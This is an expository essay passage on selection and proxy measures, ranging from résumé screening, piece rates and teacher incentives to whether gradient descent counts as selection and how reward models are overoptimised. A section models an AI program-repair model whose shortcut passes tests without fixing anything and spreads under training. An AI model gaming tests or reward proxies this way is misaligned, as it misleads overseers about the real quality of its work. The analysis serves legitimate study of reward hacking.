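Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. These are simulations with older models, so the size of the effect in current hiring is uncertain.

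Two simple changes reduced the bias by between 17% and 63%, depending on the model. One was to tell the model to ignore where a résumé came from and consider only its substance. The other was to combine the model's decision with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing.

An applicant can benefit from this bias without gaming anything. Someone might correct their grammar with the same model the employer uses for screening and not know that the two match. The screen would still favour their résumé, and the shortlist would contain more people who used that model, whether or not they were better at the job. Xu and colleagues warn that over repeated rounds of hiring, the favoured style could become entrenched among applicants. This could happen through inheritance if people used successful résumés as templates without knowing why those résumés had succeeded.

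An applicant is gaming the filter if they find out which model the employer uses to score résumés and have it rewrite theirs to score higher, without adding relevant information. Preparing for a test is also gaming if the applicant memorises leaked answers, but not if they improve a skill needed for the job through practice, because that serves the employer's purpose.

The score may remain useful even when applicants try to make a good impression. Fine found evidence that applicants to the financial institutions did this, yet their scores predicted performance about as well as employees' scores did. One possible reason is that if everyone exaggerates by a similar amount, the scores rise but the ranking stays the same. The score becomes less useful when some applicants exaggerate much more than others, because the employer then selects partly for exaggeration.

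## How much is selection and how much is people changing what they do?

When an employer starts to reward a measure, existing staff may work differently, and different people may join or stay. In the Price equation, the first effect is within-unit change and the second is selection. At an American company that fits car windscreens, changes in who worked there accounted for up to four ninths of a large rise in output. In an experiment with Rwandan teachers, changes in who was teaching accounted for about a fifth of the gain in pupils' test scores, although that estimate is very uncertain.

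### Piece rates at Safelite

In 1994 and 1995, Safelite Glass Corporation, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, switched its installers from hourly pay to about $20 for each piece of glass they fitted. It guaranteed them a minimum of about $11 an hour. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) analysed monthly records of 3,707 installers over 19 months.

Lazear first compared output under the two systems, allowing for the month and year because demand for car glass varies with the weather. The logarithm of units fitted per day was 0.36 higher under piece rates. When he compared each worker's output before and after the switch, the difference fell to 0.20. He reports these results as gains of 36% and 20%, but differences in logarithms understate large percentage increases, and the exact figures are 43% and 22%. This probably explains why the published version, *Performance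 Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000), puts the total rise at 44%.

Increases in individual workers' output therefore account for five ninths of the rise. Lazear attributes the rest to who stayed and who joined, but some of it may reflect differences between areas. Safelite brought lower-wage areas into the scheme first, and the comparison without individual baselines doesn't separate the effects of area from those of selection. Selection could therefore have looked larger or smaller than it was.

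The turnover records show some selection. The switch raised the share of installers leaving each month by about 0.7 percentage points, a fifth of the usual rate. Productive installers were less likely to leave than unproductive ones, and this difference grew under piece rates. The evidence on new hires is weaker. People hired after the switch fitted 3.00 units a day, against 3.17 for earlier hires working under the same piece rates. Lazear argues that the new hires were better after adjusting for their inexperience. But part of the improvement he attributes to experience may come from poor workers leaving, in which case his adjustment is too large.

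This kind of selection can happen without the company choosing anybody. Under hourly pay, fast installers earned little more than slow ones, so they had a reason to look for work elsewhere. Piece rates gave fast installers a reason to stay or apply. The guarantee kept the slowest workers' pay about the same, so the job became no more attractive to even slower workers. Lazear's model predicts that average ability will rise under these conditions.

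Sick leave shows how misleading an average can be. Paid sick hours fell by almost 60% after the switch, which looks like a response to the new incentive, since an installer at home fits no windscreens. But when Lazear compared each worker with himself, there was virtually no change. Nearly all of the fall came from turnover, as people who often took sick leave left and people who seldom took it arrived. (Only a small fraction of the workforce was eligible for sick pay.)

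Units per day is a proxy, since Safelite also wanted the glass fitted properly. Bad work usually showed up quickly as a broken windscreen, and the installer responsible had to replace it in his own time and pay for the glass before he could take another paid job. Safelite also assigned some repairs at random to workers in the same shop, who did them unpaid and could put pressure on a careless colleague. The fastest careless installers were therefore not necessarily the best paid, so selection was less likely to favour them. Profits rose after the switch, which suggests that the company got more of what it wanted, although the rules themselves are not evidence that quality held up.

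Such rules protect only the kinds of quality they cover. In *The High Quality of Piece Rate*, Silverman and Perekoppi studied technicians at a large company providing energy-related home services. Technicians on piece rates finished jobs faster than those on hourly wages and had similar defect rates, but their customers were less satisfied. The lower satisfaction could have come from how technicians behaved under piece rates or from which technicians worked under them.

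### Two lotteries in Rwanda

Safelite did not randomise its switch to piece rates. *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants* (Leaver, Ozier and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in Rwanda that randomised twice, once to affect who applied for teaching jobs and once to set how the recruits were paid.

The experiment used two contracts with the same expected cost. The performance contract paid a yearly bonus of 100,000 Rwandan francs, about 15% of salary, to the top fifth of teachers in each district. Half of a teacher's score came from pupils' test results, and half from the teacher's attendance, lesson plans and observed teaching. The fixed contract paid every teacher 20,000 francs.

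In the first stage, the researchers divided the jobs in six districts into 18 labour markets by district and subject group. They advertised the performance contract in seven markets chosen at random, the fixed contract in another seven, and a mixture in the remaining four. In the second stage, after the recruits had started work, they assigned each of the 164 schools at random to one of the two contracts, regardless of what the advertisements had promised. The recruits had not expected this. Each recruit also received 80,000 francs for staying until the end of the year, so that nobody would be worse off, and none turned down the new contract.

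Some recruits therefore worked under the same contract after answering different advertisements. Apart from chance, a difference between their pupils' results must come from who took the job or from disappointment at the change, though the researchers found no sign of disappointment. Other recruits answered the same advertisement but worked under different contracts, so a difference between their pupils' results shows how people responded to the contract itself. The estimates below are in standard deviations of pupils' test scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

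| Effect of the performance contract | First year | Second year | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| When advertised (selection) | −0.03 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.16) | 0.01 (−0.04 to 0.08) |
| When in force (behaviour) | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.15) | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.28) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.21) |

In the second year the two effects add up to 0.20, and selection contributes a fifth of that. But the estimate for selection is imprecise because it is based on only 18 labour markets. The true effect of selection could have been slightly harmful, or as large as the estimated effect on behaviour.

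The advertisements changed who took the jobs. When recruits arrived, the researchers gave each of them 2,000 francs and let them choose how much to keep and how much to give to their pupils as school supplies. Recruits who had answered the advertisement for the performance contract gave away about 10 percentage points less of the money. This fits the common fear that bonuses attract people who care less about the work, but how much a recruit gave had little to do with how much their pupils learned. The two groups also did not differ significantly on a test of subject knowledge.

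A ministry that wanted only higher test scores would have no reason to object to this selection, but one that also wanted teachers to set an example of generosity might. Leaver and colleagues acknowledge that pupils of the less generous teachers may have become more selfish or developed different social skills, but they did not measure these effects.

Some of the change in behaviour was honest effort. Teachers under the performance contract were present 8 percentage points more often on days of unannounced visits, even though attendance was already close to 90%. Observers also rated their teaching 0.10 points higher on a four-point scale. This second improvement would be gaming if it occurred only while the observer was in the room, which Leaver and colleagues note is possible.

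The researchers made the pupils' tests hard to game. They drew the pupils at random from lists made months earlier, so a teacher could not keep weak pupils out. At the end of the first year they added pupils who had not taken the baseline test, in case teachers had coached only those who had. But the researchers measured learning with the same tests that determined teachers' bonuses, so narrow preparation for this kind of test would look the same in the results as better teaching.

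### Threatened teachers in Washington

Both studies are mainly about who takes or keeps a job when pay depends on output. In 2009–10, the public schools in Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a scheme that gives every teacher a yearly score between 100 and 400. For most teachers, three quarters of the score came from classroom observations. The schools dismissed teachers who scored below 175. Those who scored between 175 and 249 lost their jobs if they didn't reach 250 within a year.

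A teacher who scores 249 is probably much like one who scores 250, but only the first faces dismissal. *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2013) estimates the effect of this threat by comparing teachers just below and just above the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. The comparison leaves out teachers whom the schools dismissed for a second low rating. The threat raised voluntary departures by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than half. Threatened teachers who stayed scored 0.27 standard deviations higher the next year than they would have without the threat. At the upper threshold of 350, where teachers could qualify for a large permanent pay rise by reaching that score again, the incentive raised later scores by 0.24 standard deviations.

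Some of the 0.27 improvement may come from selection rather than changed behaviour. If the teachers who left because of the threat would have done worse the next year than those who stayed, their departure would raise the average even if nobody improved. If 80% of teachers would have stayed without the threat and 69% stayed with it, the threat removed about 14% of those who would otherwise have remained. If those were exactly the teachers who would have scored lowest the next year, and scores are normally distributed, losing them would raise the average by 0.26 standard deviations, nearly the whole effect. If the tendency to leave had a correlation of only −0.5 with the next year's score, the rise would be 0.13. Teachers near the threshold probably also differ less from one another than teachers in general do, which would reduce the effect of selection. Much of the improvement is therefore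 likely to be real change, but the two published estimates do not separate selection from behaviour as cleanly as the Rwandan lotteries do.

A What Works Clearinghouse review for the US Department of Education (2014) concluded that the working paper did not meet its standards, because it lacked the information needed to check whether the groups were comparable at the start. The journal version, *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2015), reports the same main estimates. *Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?* (Dee, James and Wyckoff, 2019) studied a later version of the scheme and again found that dismissal threats increased both departures and the performance of teachers who returned. All these estimates apply only to teachers near a threshold.

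The teachers' jobs depended on the score that improved, so part of the gain could be gaming, or leniency by evaluators who did not want a colleague dismissed. Cheating on pupils' tests probably explains little of it, because those tests counted directly towards the individual ratings of fewer than a fifth of the teachers studied, and leaving these teachers out did not change the results. Evidence on pupils also suggests real gains. Dee, James and Wyckoff (2021) cite a 2017 study by Adnot and colleagues as showing that parts of IMPACT initially raised pupils' achievement. According to Leaver and colleagues, the same study found that the low-performing teachers who quit were replaced by better ones.

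### When selection helps and when it harms

Unlike in the hypothetical field of laboratories, selection at Safelite favoured workers who were close to what the company wanted, as long as the windscreens they installed did not break.

Leaver and colleagues describe three recruitment experiments in which similar changes to what a job offered had different effects. In Mexico, higher base salaries for civil servants attracted applicants who were both more skilled and more motivated. In Zambia, advertising a community health job as a step in a career attracted some less public-spirited applicants, but the people hired were more talented and just as public-spirited, and health outcomes improved. In Uganda, the expectation of higher earnings deterred public-spirited applicants for a job as a village promoter, and the people who took the job worked less hard and left sooner. The Ugandan result shows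 selection harming the target without anyone gaming a score, but it does not show a measure failing, because it was the expected pay that deterred the better applicants.

A large within-unit term can reflect honest improvement as well as gaming. Safelite's installers seem to have become faster the longer they worked under piece rates, probably because they were learning, although Lazear notes that slower workers leaving could also explain it. To distinguish honest improvement from gaming, an institution needs another measure of the target that has no effect on anyone's pay or job. Better work should raise both measures, while gaming will raise only the one that affects pay or jobs.

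### An experiment on selection alone

An experiment to show that a measure failed purely through selection would have to use the measure to decide who gets in without letting it affect how anyone works. Suppose a company has 10,200 qualified applicants and scores them all on their past sales without telling them. It splits them randomly into two halves, then hires the top tenth by score from one half and a tenth by lottery from the other. All 1,020 recruits get the same contract, and neither they nor their managers know how they were chosen. A year later, assessors rate the recruits' work without knowing how they were chosen, using a standard that doesn't affect pay.

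If the high scorers do worse than the lottery group, selection on the score has harmed the target. Regression to the mean could explain their doing worse than their scores suggested, so that result alone would not show harm. With a correlation of −0.1 between score and target, the high scorers would do about 0.18 standard deviations worse than the lottery group. With groups of 510, the company would have about an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

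A simpler design is to hire everyone by lottery, keep the scores sealed, and then calculate how their work varies with their scores. The company could use this to estimate the effect of any cut-off. But this design would miss any harm that high scorers do to one another, as Muir's hens did. To detect such harm, the company would have to put high scorers and lottery recruits in separate teams.

The breeding experiments that compared selected animals with unselected control lines were much like this experiment. A study in Rwanda came close with people. It compared recruits who worked under the same contract but had answered different advertisements, and found no fall in pupils' learning. But the recruits had selected themselves, knowing what the advertised contract would reward, and the performance score was not used to choose them. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full experiment on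 people.

Even that experiment would test only the effect of a filter. Testing whether the damage grows when winners are copied would also require randomly assigning trainees to supervisors from the two groups and measuring how the trainees work after they leave. Nobody appears to have done this for laboratories.

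## Is gradient descent a form of selection?

Most modern AI models learn by gradient descent, which alters a single model step by step rather than choosing among rival models. If the models are the units, all of this is within-unit change in the Price equation, so gradient descent is not selection. But when mutations are very small, mutation and selection on average move a model in the same direction as gradient descent. And in policy gradient training, a common method, rewarded actions become more frequent at the expense of others, which is selection if the actions are the units.

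### How gradient descent works

A neural network turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has billions of them. The loss measures how far the outputs are from what the trainer wants. The gradient ∇L lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss L would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent moves all the parameters θ a small step in the opposite direction:

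$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

Backpropagation is the usual way to calculate the gradient. It starts from the loss and works backward through the network. For example, a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then multiplies the result by b. With an input of 2, a = 1 and b = 2, the middle value is 2 and the output is 4. If the right answer is 6 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 4. The calculation then runs as follows:

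1. The loss changes at a rate of 2 × (4 − 6) = −4 as the output rises.
2. The output is b times the middle value, so the rate for b is −4 × 2 = −8.
3. The rate for the middle value is also −4 × 2 = −8, because b is 2.
4. The middle value is a times the input, so the rate for a is −8 × 2 = −16.

With a learning rate of 0.01, a rises to 1.16 and b to 2.08. The output is now 4.83, and the loss has fallen to about 1.38.

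In a large network, one backward pass gives the rates for all the parameters. Trainers usually calculate the gradient on a small random batch of examples, so each step follows a noisy estimate of the true gradient. This is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

### One model has nothing to compete with

Gradient descent on one model meets only one of Darwin's three conditions for natural selection, which is inheritance, since the model after a step closely resembles the model before it. There is no variation, because there are no other models for it to differ from, and no difference in fitness, because it always has exactly one successor. Its relative fitness is therefore 1, so the selection term in the Price equation is zero and the within-unit term accounts for the whole change.

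Training a hundred models side by side would not change this, because they would all improve together, like Lewontin's ageing stars. Selection would begin only if developers then kept the best models and deleted the rest, which is not part of gradient descent.

Backpropagation works out each gradient step from the slopes of the loss at one point. Among all sufficiently small changes of a given size, this step lowers the loss the most, so one could object that it implicitly compares all the slightly different models nearby and moves to the best one. But none of those models existed when the step was computed, so there was nothing to keep or drop.

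### Random changes that follow the gradient

The best argument for kinship is that a process which really does try out variants can end up following the gradient. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a simple procedure that never calculates a gradient:

1. Add an independent, normally distributed random number with standard deviation σ to every parameter of a network.
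2. If the loss does not rise, keep the change. If it rises by ΔL, keep the change with probability e^(−βΔL), and otherwise restore the old parameters.
3. Repeat.

The number β sets how strict the test is. A network with one parameter shows why the procedure works. Suppose the loss rises with slope s as the parameter increases, and each mutation is equally likely to be +σ or −σ. The procedure always keeps a downhill mutation. An uphill mutation raises the loss by σs, and the procedure keeps it with a probability of about 1 − βσs. The average movement is then

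$$\tfrac12(-\sigma) + \tfrac12\,\sigma\,(1 - \beta\sigma s) = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,s.$$

This is a step of gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Whitelam and colleagues prove the same result for any number of parameters, assuming mutations are small enough for only the slope to matter. A single run also wanders at random, but the average over many runs from the same starting point follows the gradient. They also observed the correspondence in simulations of shallow and deep networks with mutations of ordinary size.

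If the procedure rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the average movement still points down the gradient, but its size no longer depends on how steep the slope is. Whitelam and colleagues also note that more complicated schemes, such as populations of communicating networks, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

This procedure involves selection even though it uses only one network. At each step, the old network and its mutant form a population of two, and only one is kept.

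### More offspring and larger populations

*Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) extended the result to an algorithm in which a parent has M mutated offspring. The best offspring replaces the parent unless the parent has a lower loss. When mutations are small and the loss is smooth, the parent moves down the gradient by cσ per generation on average. For large M, c is approximately √(2 ln M), which is also roughly the selection intensity when a breeder keeps only the best of M animals.

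Because c grows so slowly, extra offspring require many more evaluations of the loss for relatively little extra progress. A thousand offspring give about eight times as much progress per generation as one does, but need a thousand times as many evaluations.

Most of a random mutation is movement at right angles to the gradient, which raises the loss wherever the loss surface curves upward. Whitelam estimates that the one-offspring version is slower than gradient descent by a factor of about 2π times the sum of the curvatures in all directions, divided by the largest curvature. For a million parameters with equal curvature in every direction, that factor is about six million. But neural networks typically have a few sharply curved directions and many nearly flat ones, and for the range of curvature patterns that Whitelam cites, the factor is roughly 24 to 470. This is a scaling argument rather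 than a proof, because it assumes that the loss surface near the network is a bowl of fixed shape.

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, start from a population genetics model in which selection is strong and mutations are so rare that each one spreads through the population or dies out before the next appears. Their algorithm based on this model tests random changes separately and keeps the best. They prove that the best change approaches the SGD step as the number of tested changes goes to infinity, if the loss is smooth, the gradient is not zero and the step is very small.

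The infinite number matters a great deal because random directions rarely lie close to the gradient. When a network has 100 parameters, fewer than one in 10¹⁶ lies within 45 degrees of it, according to a formula from Kucharavy and colleagues. The averaging results don't require any single mutation to lie that close. Each surviving mutation can point mostly perpendicular to the gradient, because the perpendicular parts cancel out over many runs.

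### What the equivalence assumes

These results hold only if the loss stays the same whatever the population does, parameters vary continuously, and mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction. Real evolution departs from all of these conditions. Genes come in discrete variants, some mutations are more likely than others, and an animal's success can depend on its companions, as it did for Muir's hens.

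Large populations bring another difficulty, because several mutations can spread at the same time. The result still holds if individuals exchange genes so thoroughly that each mutation eventually spreads to everyone or disappears. This assumption rules out the formation of separate species.

The assumptions also make the result less surprising. If mutations are equally likely in every direction and so small that only the slope matters, nothing except the gradient can favour one direction over another. Almost any method that prefers a lower loss will therefore follow the gradient on average. The equivalence is good evidence that both processes reduce the loss, but weak evidence of any more specific similarity.

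### Does a shared formula make them the same?

Evolutionary biology has its own equation that resembles gradient descent. If a population's traits are normally distributed with covariance matrix P, selection changes their mean by

$$\Delta\bar z = P\,\nabla \ln \bar W,$$

where W̄ is the population's average fitness. This is the Lande equation. The population climbs the slope of average fitness, and it moves fastest in directions where its members differ most. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) applies the same calculation to evolution strategies, which are algorithms that test many parameter settings scattered around a central one. The spread of the settings takes the place of genetic variation. If it is too small, the algorithm can commit itself to the nearest peak.

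Frank's extension of the Price equation to learning algorithms covers both cases with what he calls the force-metric-bias law:

$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi.$$

The force f is the slope of performance with respect to the parameters. The metric M is a matrix that scales movement in each direction. The bias b covers changes that do not come from the current slope, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. Under natural selection, M is the covariance matrix of the traits, and Mf equals the selection term in the Price equation. Under plain gradient descent, M is the learning rate times the identity matrix, so it scales every direction equally.

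Frank extends his account from populations to single models by letting the population narrow toward a single point, where the regression slopes become gradients. But the covariance matrix, M, also shrinks to zero, and selection can't change a population without variation. To keep the model moving, M has to be set in some other way, such as by the programmer's choice of learning rate. The equation then keeps the same form, but it no longer describes competition between variants.

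If every member of a population has the same value of some parameter, selection cannot change it, however useful a change would be, whereas gradient descent can. Strong selection also tends to use up the variation it depends on, while the learning rate in gradient descent falls only if someone designs it to.

Frank calls the law "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts" and says that it is not an empirical hypothesis. He does not claim that it settles the matter, but he thinks it is useful because it makes many seemingly unrelated methods easier to compare.

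Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, wants a stronger connection between optimizers and evolution. Grimmer argues that Frank's law can separate any optimizer into parts but cannot show whether some evolutionary process would behave like that optimizer. Grimmer also objects that the acceptance rule used by Whitelam and colleagues comes from physics rather than population genetics, and that the algorithm of Kucharavy and colleagues cannot reproduce methods that treat some directions differently from others.

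Grimmer's alternative, Darwinian Lineage Simulations, begins with a very large asexual population that evolves predictably and divides it into lineages. The lineage's variance acts as the learning rate. For the lineages to add up to the original population, each must also drift at random, with a covariance of approximately

$$W = \mu^2 I - (V' - V).$$

Here μ is the size of mutations, I is the identity matrix, and V and V′ are the lineage's covariance matrices before and after one generation. With this noise added, SGD faithfully simulates asexual evolution, as do several more elaborate methods. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also needs a change to its momentum.

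This is the most demanding of the equivalence results because it specifies the noise as well as the average direction. The noise in SGD comes from the choice of training examples, and there is no reason to expect it to have the form Grimmer requires. An ordinary training run therefore does not simulate evolution in this sense, although a modified one could.

### Where mutation and the gradient part ways

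Suppose a network contains two identical modules and a safeguard that ruins the output if they disagree. In a simplified version, each module has one parameter, a or b, and the loss is

$$L = \Big(1 - \frac{a+b}{2}\Big)^2 + 10{,}000\,(a-b)^2.$$

Both parameters start at 0, so the loss is 1. The network would do better if both rose to 1.

A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises both parameters to 0.1 and lowers the loss to 0.81. The safeguard has no effect, because its slope is zero when the modules agree and the step changes them equally. If each parameter instead mutates randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1, their disagreement adds 200 to the loss on average. Fewer than one mutation in a hundred lowers the loss, compared with nearly half without the safeguard. Duplicating a module therefore protects it quite well against mutation, but not against gradient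 descent.

The example does not refute the equivalence results, because its mutations are too large for those results to apply. According to Whitelam, the equivalence can break down unless the gradient is much larger than σ times the greatest curvature. The gradient here has a length of 1.4 and the greatest curvature is 40,000, so σ would have to be far below 0.000035. The example uses a σ of 0.1, which is nearly 3,000 times that limit. If the mutations were small enough, the safeguard would hardly matter and about half of the mutations would succeed.

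The gradient step is fragile too. If the modules had started 0.001 apart, the same step would have left them about 4 apart, with a loss of around 160,000. Once the modules differ at all, gradient descent can bring them back together only if the learning rate is below 0.00005. The difference between the two methods in this example is therefore how they respond to steps of realistic size. Mutation and selection depend on the loss some distance away, while the gradient depends only on the slope at the current point.

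The randomness also differs. Suppose each training example pushes two parameters either both up or both down, and these pushes average to zero. The noise in SGD will then always move the two parameters together, while symmetric mutations will move them independently. Organisms also meet varied environments, so a fuller model of evolution could plausibly have the same kind of correlated noise, but it would differ from the models in the proofs by Whitelam and colleagues and Kucharavy and colleagues.

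Step size is a smaller problem. Gradient descent slows down on gentle slopes, but a procedure that rejects every harmful mutation does not. The looser acceptance rule, which sometimes keeps a harmful mutation, removes this difference. Practical optimizers such as Adam also rescale their steps, which arguably makes the difference unimportant. These details hardly matter for the claim that both processes reduce the loss, but they could matter a lot for predicting which of many low-loss networks training will find, and engineers do not treat optimizers as interchangeable.

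Finally, a population can split where the loss falls on two sides. Some members may go down each side, and their descendants end up with very different parameters, while a single model can go down only one. Thorough mixing would hold the population together, but a comparison that assumes such mixing leaves out one of the main differences between evolution and gradient descent.

### Selection among actions

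So far the unit has been a whole model. In reinforcement learning, where a model tries actions and receives rewards, the units can instead be actions, such as moves in a game or complete answers to questions. The model's policy π gives each action a probability. Policy-gradient training samples some actions, scores them, and changes the parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

The average reward is J = Σ π(a)R(a), where R(a) is the reward for action a. Since ∇π = π∇ log π, its gradient is

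$$\nabla J = \sum_a \pi(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a) = \mathrm{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi\big].$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so ∇ log π averages zero across the policy's actions. The mean of the product is therefore a covariance:

$$\nabla J = \mathrm{Cov}\big(R,\ \nabla\log\pi\big).$$

Moving the parameters along ∇ log π for an action makes that action more likely. The policy gradient update moves them in the directions associated with high reward. This update has the same form as the selection term in the Price equation, with reward in place of fitness.

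Actions also meet the three conditions for selection. The policy produces different actions, their rewards affect how common they become, and each batch resembles the last because nearly the same policy produces it. If the policy always chose the same action, the covariance would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

Kucharavy and colleagues describe a related contrast that Salimans and colleagues drew in 2017. Policy gradients explore by varying a model's actions, while evolution strategies vary the parameters that control those actions. Both methods therefore produce variants to select among.

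As with the laboratory head's assistants, the answer depends on what counts as the unit. Policy-gradient training is within-unit change if the units are models, but selection if they are actions. Treating actions as the units also makes the fixed-behaviour test usable, because training changes only how often a given action occurs, not the action itself.

One reasonable objection to calling this selection is that actions have no offspring. A hen's chicks descend from her whatever we decide to count, but a model's next answer comes from its parameters, and linking it to earlier answers of the same type is the analyst's choice. The Price equation permits this choice, but someone who thinks selection requires real descent could still reject it.

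The argument also doesn't extend to all gradient training. When a language model learns to predict the next word of a text, gradient descent raises the probability of the word that came next, even if the model would almost never have produced it. The model does not have to try out any words, so training does not select among its outputs by reward.

We can instead look for selection inside the network. Suppose a network's output is the sum of many routes, each of which multiplies the signal by u and then by v, with u equal to v. Gradient descent changes u in proportion to v, and v in proportion to u. A route's strength, uv, therefore grows at a rate proportional to its current strength and to how much strengthening it would reduce the loss. More useful routes grow proportionally faster than less useful ones, much as fitter lines do in a population. But this counts as selection only if we treat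 a route's strength as a number of individuals, rather than as a changing property of a single route.

### A shortcut that spreads without intent

Selection among actions can quickly favour the wrong ones, as a simple example shows. Suppose an AI model repairs programs and its reward depends on automatic tests. A real repair earns 1 point, and a shortcut that passes the tests without repairing anything earns 2. The model initially takes the shortcut 1% of the time.

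In the idealised replicator rule, each action's new share is its old share multiplied by its reward and divided by the average reward. If p is the shortcut's share, then

$$p' = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

The odds of a shortcut against an honest repair start at 1:99 and double every round, reaching 128:99 after seven rounds.

| Rounds | Shortcuts | Average reward | Programs repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.01 | 99.0% |
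| 3 | 7.5% | 1.07 | 92.5% |
| 5 | 24.4% | 1.24 | 75.6% |
| 7 | 56.4% | 1.56 | 43.6% |
| 10 | 91.2% | 1.91 | 8.8% |

The average reward rises in every round while the share of programs repaired falls. The calculation doesn't assume a model that represents the tests, plans ahead or tries to raise the score. The first shortcut could have been an accident, and the later ones are the same act repeated more often. Real models may also represent how their work is scored, but the shortcut can become the dominant behavior even if they don't.

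Actual policy-gradient training works differently. A model usually gives each action a numerical score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the power of the score. If gradient ascent on the average reward adjusts the two scores directly, each step raises the log-odds of the shortcut by

$$2\eta\,p(1-p)\,(R_{\text{shortcut}} - R_{\text{honest}}).$$

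The replicator rule raises the shortcut's log-odds by ln 2, or 0.69, every round. The softmax update multiplies the change by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the shortcut's share is 50% but about 0.01 when it is 1%, so a rare action's share changes very slowly. If we choose the learning rate so that the two rules agree at 50%, a shortcut that starts at 1% takes 41 rounds to become the majority under the softmax update and seven under the replicator rule.

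The natural gradient method removes this delay by rescaling each update according to how much it changes the probabilities. The log-odds then rise by the same amount each round, as in the replicator rule.

The two rules also respond differently when both rewards rise by the same amount. If both actions earned 10 extra points, the rewards would be 12 and 11, and shortcuts would take 53 rounds to become the majority under the replicator rule. The average softmax update would not change, because it depends on the difference between the rewards, not their ratio.

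Chance also matters, because real training uses samples. In a batch of 100 attempts, there is a 37% chance that none uses the shortcut. Such a batch gives the trainer no evidence that the shortcut earns a higher reward. A shortcut that the model never samples cannot spread this way, however large its reward would be.

Gradient descent probably differs most from selection in that a neural network calculates its scores for every action in every situation from shared parameters, instead of storing each score separately. An update that makes a shortcut more likely on one task can therefore make it more likely on others. A shortcut could become common even on tasks where the model had never tried it, or where it earns no more reward than honest work.

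## Do selection and gradient training degrade a proxy in the same way?

Some experiments use the same imperfect score in two ways, once to choose among a model's answers and once to train the model. With both methods, true quality can rise at first and then fall while the score keeps rising. But choosing among answers can make a flaw more common only by a limited factor, while each training step can build on the changes from earlier steps.

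### Best-of-n and distance from the starting model

Developers want language models to give answers that people prefer, but having people judge every answer would cost too much. Instead, they ask people to pick the better of two answers and train a reward model to predict these choices. The reward model can then score any answer, and this score is a proxy for what people want.

Best-of-n uses this score only for selection. The model writes n answers to a question, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, while reinforcement learning uses the same score to adjust them, usually by policy gradient.

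Researchers often measure how far either method has moved from the starting model by the KL divergence. If the starting model gives answer y the probability π₀(y) and the new policy gives it π(y), then

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathrm{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and large if the new one often gives answers that used to be rare.

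For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n. Let u be the share of the starting model's answers that score below a given answer. An answer wins only if the other n − 1 all score lower, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among the winners, which is log n + (n − 1)E[log u]. Among the winners, log u averages −1/n, so

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

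The formula gives 1.4 for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) notes that it is only an upper bound if answers can tie.

The factor nuⁿ⁻¹ is at most n, so if one answer in 10,000 has a flaw that the reward model overrates, best-of-100 will return a flawed answer at most 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning has no such cap, because each update changes the model that generates the next batch of answers. If one update doubles the flaw's frequency, the next can double it again.

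### One score, two curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful comparison in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the target. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of them. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

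Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Each method has its own α and β, and a larger β means the gain erodes faster. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then found that it also held up to 60,000. The second curve probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

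According to these curves, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence where the gain peaks, and reinforcement learning loses its gain at about 7.4 times the divergence of its own peak. Best-of-n would rarely get that far in practice. If its gain peaked at a divergence of 6, which takes about 1,100 answers per question, it would need about 70 billion answers per question to lose the whole gain.

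Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. The larger divergence doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because KL divergence also includes changes in behaviour that affect neither score. Suppose 1% of a model's answers use a shortcut that outscores everything else. Best-of-69 returns the shortcut half the time, at a divergence of 3.2. A method that raised the shortcut's share to 50% and kept the other answers in their old proportions would have a divergence of 1.6. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, and Wahi argues more generally that distance alone cannot rank methods by their vulnerability.

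When Gao and colleagues compared selection and reinforcement learning at equal proxy scores, the results were much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the lower gold score at first but later reached a higher peak. On this evidence, gradient training isn't consistently better or worse than selection.

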